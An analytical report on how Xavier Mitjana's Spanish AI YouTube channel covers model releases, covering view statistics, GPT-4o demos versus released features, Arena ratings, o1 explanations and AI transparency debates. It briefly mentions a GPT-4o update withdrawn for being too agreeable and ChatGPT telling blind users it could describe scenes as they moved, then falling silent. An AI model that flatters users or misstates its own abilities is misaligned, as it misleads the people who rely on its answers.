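# How Xavier Mitjana's YouTube channel presents new AI models and judges their progress

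## The channel, its audience and the pace of its coverage

Xavier Mitjana explains artificial intelligence in Spanish on the YouTube channel that carries his name. He says his profession is marketing. In *ChatGPT + Stable Diffusion*, a free beginners' guide written when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, he introduced himself as a specialist in creating content for communication and marketing campaigns, with a passion for popularising technology. He described his channel as a place for tutorials on new content tools, advice on personal branding and plenty about AI and Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Most of the 18 videos linked in the guide are practical lessons, such as how to install Stable Diffusion on a home computer or start using ChatGPT.

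By 2026 journalists were also asking him about AI policy. On 13 September that year, after the heads of several AI companies had spoken of a need to slow development, a Spanish public radio programme introduced him as a populariser and specialist in AI. In RTVE's written summary of the broadcast, *Xavier Mitjana, especialista en IA, pide transparencia sobre los modelos de Inteligencia*, he agrees that the technology is moving very fast and may carry risks, but he asks the companies for transparency because people who cannot see what a laboratory has built can only trust its opinion.

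The best figures for his audience come from vidIQ's *Xavier Mitjana* (2025), a statistics page from a company that sells tools to YouTube creators. On 12 August 2025 the channel had 295,000 subscribers, 19.48 million views and 328 videos with an average length of 20 minutes. vidIQ gave the channel's age as four years, which works out at about 82 videos a year, or one every four or five days. If vidIQ rounded the age down and the channel was close to five years old, the rate drops to about 66 videos a year. The videos averaged about 59,000 views each, but this is a poor guide to any particular video because older ones have had more time to accumulate views. The audience and the pace may have changed since August 2025.

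### Release videos and what goes into them

The 328 videos include tutorials, equipment reviews and release videos, which explain a newly announced AI model or product. vidIQ does not separate these types, so its page does not show how often Mitjana publishes release videos. One clear example of a release video is his video on GPT-4o, which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in 2024. In his description, reproduced in Video Highlight's *GPT-4o*, he promises use cases, capabilities and an analysis of all the available information. The last chapter starts just before the 22-minute mark, so the video is a little longer than his average.

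Much of the material for such a video comes from the model's developer, which chooses the demonstrations it publishes. OpenAI, for example, filled its announcement of Sora, a model that generates video from text, with clips. The Catalan version, *Crear vídeo a partir de text*, states that Sora generated all of them directly, without modification. But OpenAI could have generated many clips for each one it showed, so a viewer learns what Sora could do on a good attempt and not much about how often it produced results that good.

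When the presenter tests a model himself, he picks the requests, sees the failures, and can try again to find out whether a good result was luck. But a few requests chosen by one person make a small and rather personal sample.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which people score and compare models, deal with the size problem. Developers like to present benchmark scores first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported record scores on many benchmarks, including GDPval, a set of professional work tasks. A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) admitted that problems of tone, relevance and conversational flow do not always show up in benchmarks, although users notice them every day. A presenter who spends an hour talking to the model has a fair chance of noticing them too.

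A claim of progress needs a baseline, the earlier model or score with which a presenter compares the new one. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described GPT-5.1 Thinking as faster on simple tasks and more persistent on complex ones. The baseline was GPT-5, the model it refined. Someone who had last used GPT-3.5 would have seen a much bigger improvement, and someone who used a rival's model every day might have seen none.

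### Views around the launch of GPT-5

vidIQ's daily figures for 14 July to 12 August 2025 allow a rough check of whether new models bring people to the channel, because OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August. The channel gained 523,113 views over those 30 days, and 98,038 of them (19%) came in the three days from 7 to 9 August, a tenth of the period. The highest daily count was 45,582 views, on 9 August.

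| Dates in 2025 | Views gained | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July–12 August (whole table) | 523,113 | 17,437 |
| 29–31 July (highest three days in a row before the launch) | 72,452 | 24,151 |
| 4–6 August (just before the launch) | 31,263 | 10,421 |
| 7–9 August (launch and two days after) | 98,038 | 32,679 |
| 10–12 August | 37,499 | 12,500 |

Views roughly tripled from the three days before the launch to the three days that began with it, 7 to 9 August. The weekend does not explain the increase, because the other three Saturdays in the table averaged under 10,000 views, and the one a week before Saturday 9 August had the lowest figure of the month, 3,968. The channel gained about 98,000 views over the three days, compared with about 47,000 at the average daily rate of the other 27 days. The extra 51,000 or so is slightly less than the channel's average for a single video, so if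 the release caused the increase, its effect was clear but not enormous.

The August rise in views was probably due at least in part to the release of GPT-5, but vidIQ's table gives only the combined views of all 328 videos, without naming them. Mitjana may have published one or more videos about GPT-5 in those days, or something unrelated that did well, and an old tutorial may have started to circulate again. The channel also reached about 35,000 views on both 18 July and 31 July, without GPT-5. A channel that publishes every four or five days should show a bump after many of its uploads, whatever they are about. The August rise, however, built up over three days, from 20,838 views to 31,618 and then 45,582, while the July peaks each followed a much lower day and fell by more than half the next day. Continued searches for the same subject could explain the August pattern, as could two or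 three uploads close together.

Each daily figure is the difference between two readings of the channel's total views. vidIQ does not give the hour of these readings, so some views listed under one date may belong to the day before or after. The figures also cover only one launch. A more convincing test would compare the view counts of individual videos around a dozen launch dates with those on days without a launch.

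The extra viewers do not seem to have subscribed in large numbers. vidIQ rounds subscribers to the nearest thousand or so, and the count rose a step on 16 July, 24 July, 2 August and 12 August, at intervals of eight, nine and ten days. The longest interval includes the GPT-5 launch, whereas a wave of new subscribers would have shortened it. The rounding could easily hide a few hundred new subscribers, though.

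### What a presenter can test, and how soon

By 12 August the channel's daily views had fallen to 7,836, slightly fewer than on the day before the launch. If GPT-5 did cause the rise, a presenter who tested the model for a week before publishing would have missed nearly all of the extra views. The audience for release videos arrives in the first days, when presenters have had the least time to check whether the developer's account is right.

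It is hard to tell from the outside how Mitjana handles that tension. Video Highlight's page for the GPT-4o video gives no publication date, so it doesn't show how long after OpenAI's announcement his analysis appeared. The dates on YouTube would show this delay for a whole run of releases. Even then, a short delay would not reveal how much he had tested the model, because a video published within hours may include several of his own tests or none, depending on who had access.

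Access to new models varies widely between releases, and Sora is the extreme case. OpenAI announced it on 15 February 2024 and was still limiting it to selected creators in May, according to an Inquirer article, *Watch the first-ever music video made with OpenAI’s Sora* (2024). At the announcement, OpenAI had given access only to specialists who tested it for harms and risks and to a number of visual artists, designers and film-makers. A presenter outside those groups couldn't test Sora himself. He could only play OpenAI's clips, read out the prompts (one asked for two pirate ships battling inside a cup of coffee) and comment on the results.

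After a wait of almost ten months, OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers in 155 countries in December 2024, but people in the European Union had to wait some weeks longer, according to UDIT's *Sora* (2024). A presenter in Spain could therefore have made a careful video about Sora that December without any legitimate way to try it from home, while a colleague in Mexico might have had it running on the day of release, if Mexico was among the 155 countries.

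Sora also changed during the delay. In February, OpenAI said it could generate videos of up to a minute, but according to UDIT, the version subscribers received in December made clips of up to 20 seconds. A February video that repeated OpenAI's figure would have reported the announcement accurately, but it would have been quite misleading for viewers who planned to use the tool. Only a warning that the public version might differ would have prevented this.

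Text models usually reach the public faster. GPT-5 was rolling out to ChatGPT users when West Virginia University (2025) described it in a newsletter. Plus and Pro subscribers had higher limits, and GPT-5 Pro, a separate version for long reasoning, was available on paid plans. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.1 on the day it announced the model, 12 November 2025, starting with paying users. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) presents a May 2026 update to ChatGPT's default model that was available to everyone. A presenter with a paid account can often test such releases himself on the first day, and he should not have needed a paid account for the May 2026 update.

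In one day, a presenter can compare the new model with the old one on his usual requests, check whether it writes natural Spanish, and try to repeat one of the lab's demonstrations with a request of his own. He can hardly find out how often it fails over a month of work, or whether the usage limits become a nuisance. He will also have few scores from anyone but the developer, since independent testers need access and time as well. Whether the presenter used the model himself, and whether he tells viewers so, therefore matters more than how many hours after the release an early video appears.

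### The links under the GPT-4o video

A surge of viewers gives Mitjana a larger audience for his other offerings. His description of the GPT-4o video opens with a link to information about his academy, followed by an invitation to his newsletter, which comes with a writing assistant as a gift. The academy link's address contains the Spanish words for "AI course", but the description gives no price. His sources, two pages on OpenAI's site, and the chapter marks come next. Further down, he offers a free guide to Stable Diffusion and lists his social media accounts and an email address for commercial enquiries.

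At the end of the description, Mitjana tells viewers that he receives a very small commission, at no extra cost to them, when they buy something through one of his affiliate links, which let the seller identify him as the person who referred the customer. He says this helps keep the channel sustainable. He does not mark which links are affiliate links, but the two to OpenAI have no visible referral code.

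Mitjana's free guide promotes more products, listing eight computer parts on Amazon next to a video about the machine he built for Stable Diffusion, and later eight alternatives to ChatGPT. He makes much the same disclosure there, again saying only that he earns money from some of the links.

These arrangements could influence a presenter. A commission rewards him for recommending things people can buy, but not for recommending a free model or advising viewers to keep what they have. An email address for commercial enquiries invites sponsors, who may prefer a friendly channel. If the academy charges for its courses, it does better when viewers believe that AI is changing quickly and that they need help to keep up, so its owner has a reason to see a new model as a large advance. The newsletter works more slowly, by letting him reach people who came for one launch again at the next.

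Mitjana also faces pressure not to oversell AI tools. People who take a course in these tools use them, and will notice if their teacher oversold one. So will regular viewers, who have another video to judge him by within a week or so.

None of this shows that money changed anything he said about a model. Testing that would require comparing, across many videos, his verdicts on products that pay him a commission with those on products that do not. The GPT-4o video would be a weak test, since OpenAI was offering that model to free users and Mitjana's links to the company do not appear to earn him anything.

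## Demonstrations, test scores and access in the GPT-4o video

The GPT-4o video is a single, older example, but Mitjana's description includes its chapter marks. They divide the video into a 30-second introduction, voice examples (0:30 to 11:29), capabilities (to 16:27), benchmarks and the API (to 21:53), and a last chapter on free users. An API lets developers use a model from inside their own programs. The voice examples last 10 minutes and 59 seconds, half of the time before the last chapter. Capabilities take up 23% of that time, and benchmarks and the API 25%.

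Video Highlight's English outline describes what happens inside the chapters, but it is a machine summary that nobody may have checked, and it has many mistakes. The model appears as GPT-4 in most places, as "gpt p40" in two and as "GPT-4 OVNI" in others. "OVNI", Spanish for UFO, is presumably the software's error for "omni", which the "o" in GPT-4o stands for. A reader who trusted these names would confuse GPT-4o with GPT-4, which OpenAI released 14 months earlier. The order of topics looks more reliable, because the one heading with a time attached, 916 seconds (15:16), falls in the chapter where its subject belongs. The outline doesn't preserve Mitjana's wording, and it may omit warnings he gave.

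### Eleven minutes of voice

GPT-4o's voice was a real technical change. ChatGPT had previously used three models in sequence for spoken conversation. One turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an answer, and a third read it aloud. The middle model handled only text, so it could not detect tone or background noise, or produce laughter or singing. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the launch page of 13 May, gives average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o processed audio directly and answered in 0.32 seconds on average. People can notice that difference far more easily in a clip than on a chart, so it is reasonable to spend half a video on it.

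The examples begin with the model helping blind people, including a man hailing a taxi. It then gives advice with some humour, changes voice and rhythm on request, harmonises, speaks sarcastically and translates. The examples closely match OpenAI's own demonstrations. VentureBeat described OpenAI videos in which the model put on a sarcastic voice and translated between Spanish and English. Windows Central described live translation from Italian at the launch event.

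According to the summary, the model kept an American accent in the Spanish translation. If the remark is Mitjana's own, it shows how a Spanish-speaking presenter can add to someone else's clip by noticing what many English-speaking reviewers would miss. OpenAI promised improved accents when it released the voice mode that September.

### The taxi, before and after release

Andy Lane, the blind man in OpenAI's taxi clip, described the filming in Gokul's *OpenAI live stream discussion* (2024), a thread on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products. OpenAI wanted the footage for its launch and sent a representative with the new model on her phone. Lane told the model to stay silent until it saw a taxi. After a while he worried that it had forgotten and asked, and it answered that it was still looking. Then it announced a taxi and commented on his guide dog leading him in. Lane was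 delighted and thought OpenAI's stage demonstrations represented the model fairly, but he warned that it still occasionally made things up and needed a good network connection.

The clip is good evidence that, at least once, the model watched a street through a phone camera, waited, and spoke at the right moment. As with the Sora clips, viewers cannot tell how many attempts OpenAI made. Suppose, for illustration, that a model succeeds in three out of ten attempts. A crew that films five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one good take (1 − 0.7⁵), and the audience would see only that take.

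As with Sora, the released product differed from the demonstration. OpenAI began releasing live video in ChatGPT on 12 December 2024, seven months after the launch. The next day, in another AppleVis thread, Doll Eye's *Like buses, they all turn up at once* (2024), Gokul reported that the app would not monitor the video and speak unprompted, so it could not help anyone hail a taxi. He suspected that OpenAI had imposed this limit deliberately. Doll Eye had asked for an alert when a coffee pod landed on the worktop but did not get one. A third user asked ChatGPT to report anyone it saw and then stepped in front of the camera, but it stayed silent.

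*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic trial with much the same result. Eight blind or low-vision people used the released product for everyday tasks, indoors and outdoors. ChatGPT did well when the scene was still. For example, it correctly picked out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa from three, and it helped one man tilt a label away from the glare. All eight participants tried to make it describe things continuously as they moved, and none succeeded. One woman asked 18 times whether it could see an umbrella before she found it. ChatGPT sometimes told people it could describe the scene as they moved the camera, then fell silent when they did. Its directions were mostly wrong or unclear.

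Eight people are too few for a precise failure rate, but they and the forum users were missing the same function, which the taxi clip depended on. Lane's account gives no reason to think that OpenAI faked the clip, but a viewer who took it as a preview of the app would have wrongly expected the app to have that function.

### Images, recordings and the question of an own test

The capabilities chapter then covers characters that stay consistent across several images, 3D objects made from images, summaries of videos and voice notes, and the identification of speakers in a recording. OpenAI's launch page illustrates consistency with a robot that types a diary entry on a typewriter, adds a second one on the same sheet, and then rips the sheet in two. Keeping the robot, the page and the text recognisable from one picture to the next is difficult, and useful to anyone who illustrates a story or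 designs a campaign.

People who immediately tried this in ChatGPT were disappointed. In *Unable to replicate GPT-4o capabilities*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a frustrated user said they could not reproduce the launch page's examples in the app or through the API, even after setting aside those that needed voice or video. The user wondered whether OpenAI had made them with internal tools. OpenAI explains further down the launch page that it was releasing text and image inputs and text outputs, so in May 2024 the public could give GPT-4o images but not yet generate them with it.

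This makes it very unlikely that Mitjana tested most of the video's examples himself. If he published soon after the launch, he could not have tried the new voice or the image generation without special access, and there is no sign that he had any. He could have tested the model's written Spanish or asked it about a photograph, because OpenAI began releasing those features to paying subscribers on the first day. Video Highlight's summary mentions no such test, and the only sources he links are OpenAI's launch page and its companion page about free users. But the software could have left out a short test, and one video doesn't show how often he tests models in general.

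### Test scores, tokens and cost

The chapter that starts at 16:27 covers benchmark scores, a Chatbot Arena result, tokens and the API. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4o matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, and did better in other languages, vision and audio. The improvement outside English was more interesting for someone who writes in Spanish.

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes one at a time. OpenAI charges developers by the token, so a language that needs more tokens costs more to use. The launch page shows how many tokens the same short greeting took in 20 languages before and after the change. The last column below adds the API price, which OpenAI set at half of GPT-4 Turbo's.

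| Language | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction in tokens | Reduction in cost, with the halved price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 29 | 26 | 10.3% | 55% |
| English | 27 | 24 | 11.1% | 56% |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 65.6% | 83% |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 77.2% | 89% |

For Spanish, nearly all of the saving came from the price cut. A €1,000 bill for Spanish text with GPT-4 Turbo would have fallen to €500 from the price cut alone, and to about €448 with the lower token count included. For Gujarati, the same bill would have fallen to about €114. Gujarati had needed more than five times as many tokens as English for this greeting and now needed less than one and a half times as many, while Spanish remained almost level with English.

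Video Highlight's summary lists both Hindi and Spanish as languages with substantial token reductions. That is true for Hindi but exaggerated for Spanish, and the exaggeration could be Mitjana's or the software's. The Spanish figure also depends on a difference of three tokens in a single sentence, so one token more or fewer in the new count would change the reduction to 7% or 14%. The figures for Indian languages have better support, because Microsoft compared longer texts and found average reductions of 64.2% for Hindi and 74.4% for Gujarati.

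Most of Mitjana's viewers would not have noticed any of this on a bill, because ChatGPT subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee however many tokens they use. People who built their own assistants through the API did benefit, and they could also fit about 12% more Spanish into the model's context window, the 128,000 tokens it could process at once.

### What was free, and when it reached Spain

Mitjana put the word "free" in the title of the video. According to the machine summary, he tells viewers in the last chapter that a free account can search the internet, analyse data, understand images and accept files, while paying users can also create their own assistants and have ChatGPT remember things between conversations. OpenAI's companion page, *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*, lists the same free features but adds two conditions. Free users could send only a limited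 number of messages, depending on demand, before ChatGPT switched them to the older GPT-3.5, and some of the tools would take weeks to arrive. Plus subscribers had a message limit up to five times as high.

The only clear disagreement is over Memory, which OpenAI listed among the features coming to free users but the summary limits to paying ones. A viewer in Spain may not have had it on either plan, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) show that Plus users received Memory on 29 April 2024, except in Europe and Korea. The summary also mentions a desktop application but omits that it was for Mac computers and that Plus users got it first.

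The voice shown in the examples was not available on launch day, when OpenAI planned to offer an early test version to Plus subscribers within weeks. It then aimed for June and moved the date to July over safety concerns, according to Windows Central (2024), but missed July as well. Paying users in most countries got the new voice in late September. BGR's *Why I Still Can't Use Advanced Voice Mode* (2024) is a complaint by a Plus subscriber in the European Union who still had to wait. Plus users there got access on 22 October, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024). Live video took longer, and TestingCatalog (2025) dates the start of its European release to 30 January 2025. OpenAI announced image generation with GPT-4o on 25 March in *Presentem la generació d'imatges amb 4o* (2025).

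| Feature | First wide release | Release in Spain | Days from the launch to release in Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New voice | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 162 |
| Live video | 12 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 262 |
| Image generation | 25 March 2025 | No separate date found | 316, if Spain had it on the day of the announcement |

The table counts from the launch on 13 May 2024 because Video Highlight's page does not give the video's date. If Mitjana published within a few days of the launch, his viewers in Spain waited more than five months to try the kind of conversation that fills half of the timed chapters, and then needed a paid account. Free users elsewhere got a "sneak peek" at the start of October, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Free Users Finally Get Advanced Voice Mode, But There's A Catch* (2024), but OpenAI again left out the EU. The released voice also differed somewhat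 from the one in the clips, as The Decoder noted in September that it could not sing or hum, or process images and video.

These delays matter because the channel offers many practical lessons, and viewers may well want to open the tool and follow along. The delays also varied among Spanish-speaking countries. Plus subscribers in Mexico and Argentina, which were not on OpenAI's list of excluded countries, could use the new voice four weeks before subscribers in Spain, and live video about seven weeks before. "Free" was accurate for the text and image features of May 2024, but not for the voices in the first half. The machine summary is not detailed enough to show whether Mitjana explained the difference, so some viewers may have thought the voices were free too.

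### What has replaced GPT-4o

OpenAI continued to change GPT-4o under the same name. Its release notes list updates in March and April 2025, and on 29 April the company withdrew the latest one because it had made the model too agreeable. By then, a demonstration from 2024 was a poor guide to how GPT-4o would answer.

By September 2026 ChatGPT's voice conversations ran on another model, GPT-Live-1, which could use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions. In November OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Sol the default in ChatGPT and announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December (Qué!, *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto*, 2026). *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) described fans of the old model who thought its replacement was worse.

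## How the channel judges whether a new model is a large advance

Mitjana judged GPT-4o very favourably. According to Video Highlight's machine summary, he describes it as a substantial leap over earlier models such as GPT-3.5. He cites OpenAI's benchmark scores and a steep rise on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models. He also likes that a single faster, cheaper model can do the work of several. The summary includes hardly any reservations apart from technical limits, such as the model's lack of knowledge about events after October 2023, but the software may have left others out.

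Mitjana's method of judging models is known from only one video, because no written account has turned up of his comments on GPT-4, Sora, o1, o3, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5, Gemini or Claude, or of his 2026 release videos. His verdict in that video does contain a claim that can be checked with numbers.

### What the Arena rating meant

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, introduced the site as a series of anonymous battles between randomly chosen models. A visitor asks a question, reads two answers and votes for the better one without knowing which models wrote them. The site turned these votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The gap between two ratings, d, gives the share of battles that the higher-rated model should win:

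expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula uses only the gap between two models' ratings, so a rating of 1300 means nothing by itself. Equal ratings give an expected win rate of 50%. A lead of 100 points gives about 64%, 200 points about 76% and 400 points about 91%. A tie counts as half a win, so an expected win rate of 58% could mean 43 wins, 30 ties and 27 losses in 100 battles.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, LMSYS, the research group that ran the Arena, posted an internal screenshot of the ratings on X. GPT-4o had been competing under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" and had 1309 points, compared with 1253 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1246 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. LMSYS called it the strongest model ever in the Arena.

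In the machine summary, GPT-4o makes a great leap over "GPT2", probably because the software treated GPT-4o's own test name as a separate model. The real GPT-2 dates from 2019, and hardly anyone would have used it as a baseline in 2024.

A file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, lists ratings for older models. The file's name dates it to 17 May 2024, four days after the launch. It puts GPT-4 Turbo between 1252 and 1259, close enough to the rating in the screenshot to combine the two sources. The last column of the table uses a lower rating for GPT-4o, 1287, from a comparison page on Hugging Face.

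| Baseline | Its rating | GPT-4o's lead at 1309 | Expected win rate at 1309 | Expected win rate at 1287 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1253 | 56 | 58% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1246 | 63 | 59% | 56% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1165 | 144 | 70% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 1120 | 189 | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 1073 | 236 | 80% | 77% |

GPT-4o should win three or four battles out of five against GPT-3.5, which most people would accept as a leap, but only 58 out of 100 against GPT-4 Turbo. Someone who asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo a few questions each might well have concluded that GPT-4 Turbo was better.

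The lower rating is probably the better estimate of GPT-4o's strength. Klu's *What is the LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard?* lists it at 1285 in September 2024, apparently after 90,695 votes, although Klu warns that the origin of its figures is not fully documented. The launch rating came from a much shorter period of voting. OpenAI also seems to have entered more than one "gpt2" chatbot, and when a company tests several versions, the one with the highest early score often owes part of that score to luck.

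### Why the baseline matters so much

GPT-3.5 was a sensible baseline for people who used ChatGPT without paying, because it was the model they had before OpenAI offered them GPT-4o. Plus subscribers already had GPT-4 Turbo, so the written answers they got improved much less. The video's title and last chapter suggest that Mitjana had free users in mind.

Even for free users, the improvement depended on the message limit, because ChatGPT went back to GPT-3.5 once they reached it. If GPT-4o answered half of a free user's messages, the expected win rate against GPT-3.5 alone would be about 62%, halfway between GPT-4o's 75% and the 50% expected when a model is compared with itself.

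The comparison with GPT-3.5 is much weaker as a statement about technical progress, because most of that improvement had already come with GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, GPT-4 Turbo is 133 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o is 189 points above it. Arena, as the site's operator is now called, reported in a May 2023 leaderboard update that GPT-4 won 79% of its battles with GPT-3.5 Turbo, excluding ties. That percentage isn't directly comparable with those in the table, which count ties as half a win and cover later versions, but it shows that part of the advance was already a year old when GPT-4o appeared. The change in May 2024 was largely in who could use a model of roughly GPT-4 Turbo's quality.

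Price gave developers another reason to choose their baseline carefully. GPT-4o cost one-sixth as much as the original GPT-4 but ten times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to Synthedia's *Accolades for OpenAI's GPT-4o Are Rising*. A company that had been using GPT-4 got better answers for less money, but one running a simple customer-service bot on GPT-3.5 had to decide whether better answers were worth paying ten times the price.

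Using the same ratings, a presenter will tend to report modest improvements if they compare each new model with the last, and leaps if they keep comparing new models with GPT-3.5, the model that made ChatGPT famous. On the May 2024 figures, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 should beat GPT-3.5 Turbo from the same month 56% of the time, and the first GPT-4 Turbo should beat that GPT-4 about 62% of the time. GPT-4o, rated 1287, should beat the first GPT-4 Turbo 55% of the time. By September 2024, o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, had 1355 points in Klu's table and should beat GPT-4o about 60% of the time. Each of these steps looks modest, but o1-preview should beat GPT-3.5 79% of the time. The percentages are approximate because the ratings come from different dates.

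Mitjana's own view is hard to place between the two, because two remarks are too little evidence of his general outlook. According to the machine-generated summary of the GPT-4o video, whose wording is not his own, he described a leap. In a September 2026 radio interview, he spoke of a technology evolving very fast, which fits either account.

### What the rating left out

The Arena figures in the table cover written conversation, whereas voice examples filled half of the timed part of Mitjana's video. Votes on written answers cannot show whether people would enjoy talking to GPT-4o. The figures also understate its progress with images. When LMSYS (2024) opened a separate arena for questions about pictures that June, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo was much clearer there than in the language arena. So there is a reasonable case for calling GPT-4o a "leap" even over GPT-4 Turbo, but it depends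 on speech and vision.

Benchmark results were also mixed. Synthedia found GPT-4o only slightly better than GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, but well ahead of rivals in mathematics and vision. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, which is so close to the maximum that even a much better model could not have gained many points.

The o1 models' lead over GPT-4o was large on one measure and small on another. OpenAI tested o1 on AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, because recent models did so well on two easier mathematics benchmarks that the scores no longer separated them. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. Yet o1-preview led the newest version of GPT-4o in Klu's table by only 20 points, an expected win rate of 53%. The o1 version that took the exam is stronger than o1-preview, but that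 is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Most Arena visitors do not ask competition mathematics questions, and both models may answer an ordinary request well.

Voters can also prefer an answer for its length or layout, which the current leaderboard tries to correct for. The highest score listed in LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* in late October 2026 was 1528, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This score isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 1287, because the older rating had no such correction. A presenter who showed the two numbers side by side would need to mention that difference.

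### How Dot CSV explained o1

Scores show how much better a model performs, but not why. When OpenAI released o1, Carlos Santana, who also explains AI in Spanish on his channel Dot CSV, concentrated on why it performed better. This report relies on another machine summary for his video, Video Highlight's *Camino a las IAs con RAZONAMIENTO SOBREHUMANO*, which has the same weaknesses as the summary of Mitjana's video. The video's description links to two research papers and OpenAI's announcement.

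Santana starts with a problem in earlier models, which answered immediately however hard the question was. Asking them to think step by step helped because they could build on what they had already written. The first paper, *STaR* (2022), turns this into a training method. A model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers, researchers keep the reasoning that leads to the right answer, and the model learns from it before trying again.

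The weakness is that bad reasoning can reach a correct answer by luck. The second paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), deals with this by checking every step. People label steps as right or wrong, and a second model learns from those labels to check new ones. A system can then write 10 or 100 chains of reasoning and give the one the checker rates highest. Santana proposes that OpenAI went further and used the checker's ratings as rewards in training. He compares this with AlphaGo, the program that learned to explore possible moves in the board game Go and beat the best human players.

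OpenAI's exam results fit part of this account. o1 scored 74% on the AIME with one attempt per problem, and 93% when the company generated 1,000 answers to each problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. But o1 already led GPT-4o with a single attempt, so choosing among many finished answers cannot explain that lead. Most of the advance must have come from training or from longer reasoning within a single attempt.

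Santana left open whether ChatGPT searched through alternatives in this way, called its reasoning imperfect, and wondered when hours of computation would be worth the cost. He was still enthusiastic overall, and saw o1 as the start of a second phase for OpenAI.

This kind of explanation helps viewers guess where the next improvements will come. If training depends on checking steps, mathematics and programming should improve faster than, say, poetry. The explanation is also more likely to be wrong than a report of scores, because OpenAI had described o1's training only in general terms. The contrast with Mitjana is tentative, as it rests on one video from each channel, about very different models. Mitjana did discuss a technical change, the replacement of several models by one, which was probably the most important change in GPT-4o.

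### The call for transparency

In September 2026, two years after o1, company heads were calling for slower AI development. Mitjana objected in his RTVE interview that secrecy had become a bigger obstacle to judging AI progress from outside, because people who cannot see the models can only trust the laboratories.

He was right that outsiders can learn a lot from using a model. Two weeks before the GPT-4o launch, a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on the Arena without documentation. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, tried it and judged it comparable to GPT-4 Turbo and sometimes better. When he asked it about himself and past speakers at a software conference, subjects on which he could spot invented details, it seemed to make up less than other models. Without OpenAI's charts, he reached a verdict close to what the ratings later showed.

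People could use the model freely but knew nothing about its training or safety tests. Some other testers thought it made things up more than GPT-4 Turbo did, according to The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?*, but outsiders couldn't settle the matter with a few questions. They also couldn't be sure who had made the model, and LMSYS confirmed only that it let developers test models anonymously. Willison found the lack of transparency both entertaining and infuriating.

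Sora had the opposite problem because the public got only clips, even though OpenAI said it was showing its research early partly to give people a sense of what AI would soon be able to do. Mitjana's demand that companies "show" their models could mean publishing information about them or letting people use them, and doing only one leaves out what people could learn from the other.

Companies can have good reasons not to release a model to everyone. *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta* (del Castillo, 2026), published two days after Mitjana's interview, reports the view of Canton, head of AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre, that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. If Canton is right, a public release that lets Mitjana check a dangerous ability also gives that ability to the people most likely to abuse it. A company may also hold back a model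 because it is unfinished or too expensive to run for millions of users. But secrecy also benefits the company, because warning about a powerful unreleased model advertises it while nobody can check the claim.

Anthropic tried a compromise in June 2026. Its launch text, which itallstartedwithaidea reposted in *Claude Fable*, introduced two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some of these removed and was available only through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing. A presenter with Fable 5 could test its writing, coding and much else himself, but he could not see how the model behaved without the safeguards, which he would need to know to judge a warning about its dangers.

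Outside evaluators can fill some of that gap, because a company can let a few people examine a model it would not release to everyone. A month after the interview, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

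OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These agreements answer perhaps half of Mitjana's objection. People no longer have to rely on the laboratory's opinion alone, and METR's presence at both companies may make it easier to notice if one describes its models too generously. But the public still has to trust someone, and the details a company has most reason to redact may be the ones that would settle an argument about risk. The agreements also cover only two companies.

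Timing is also a difficulty for someone who makes release videos. The August 2025 rise in views ended within days, so a delayed evaluation could easily miss most of the audience for a new model. Mitjana could return to the model when the report came out, or tell viewers on the first day which of the company's claims no outsider had checked yet.
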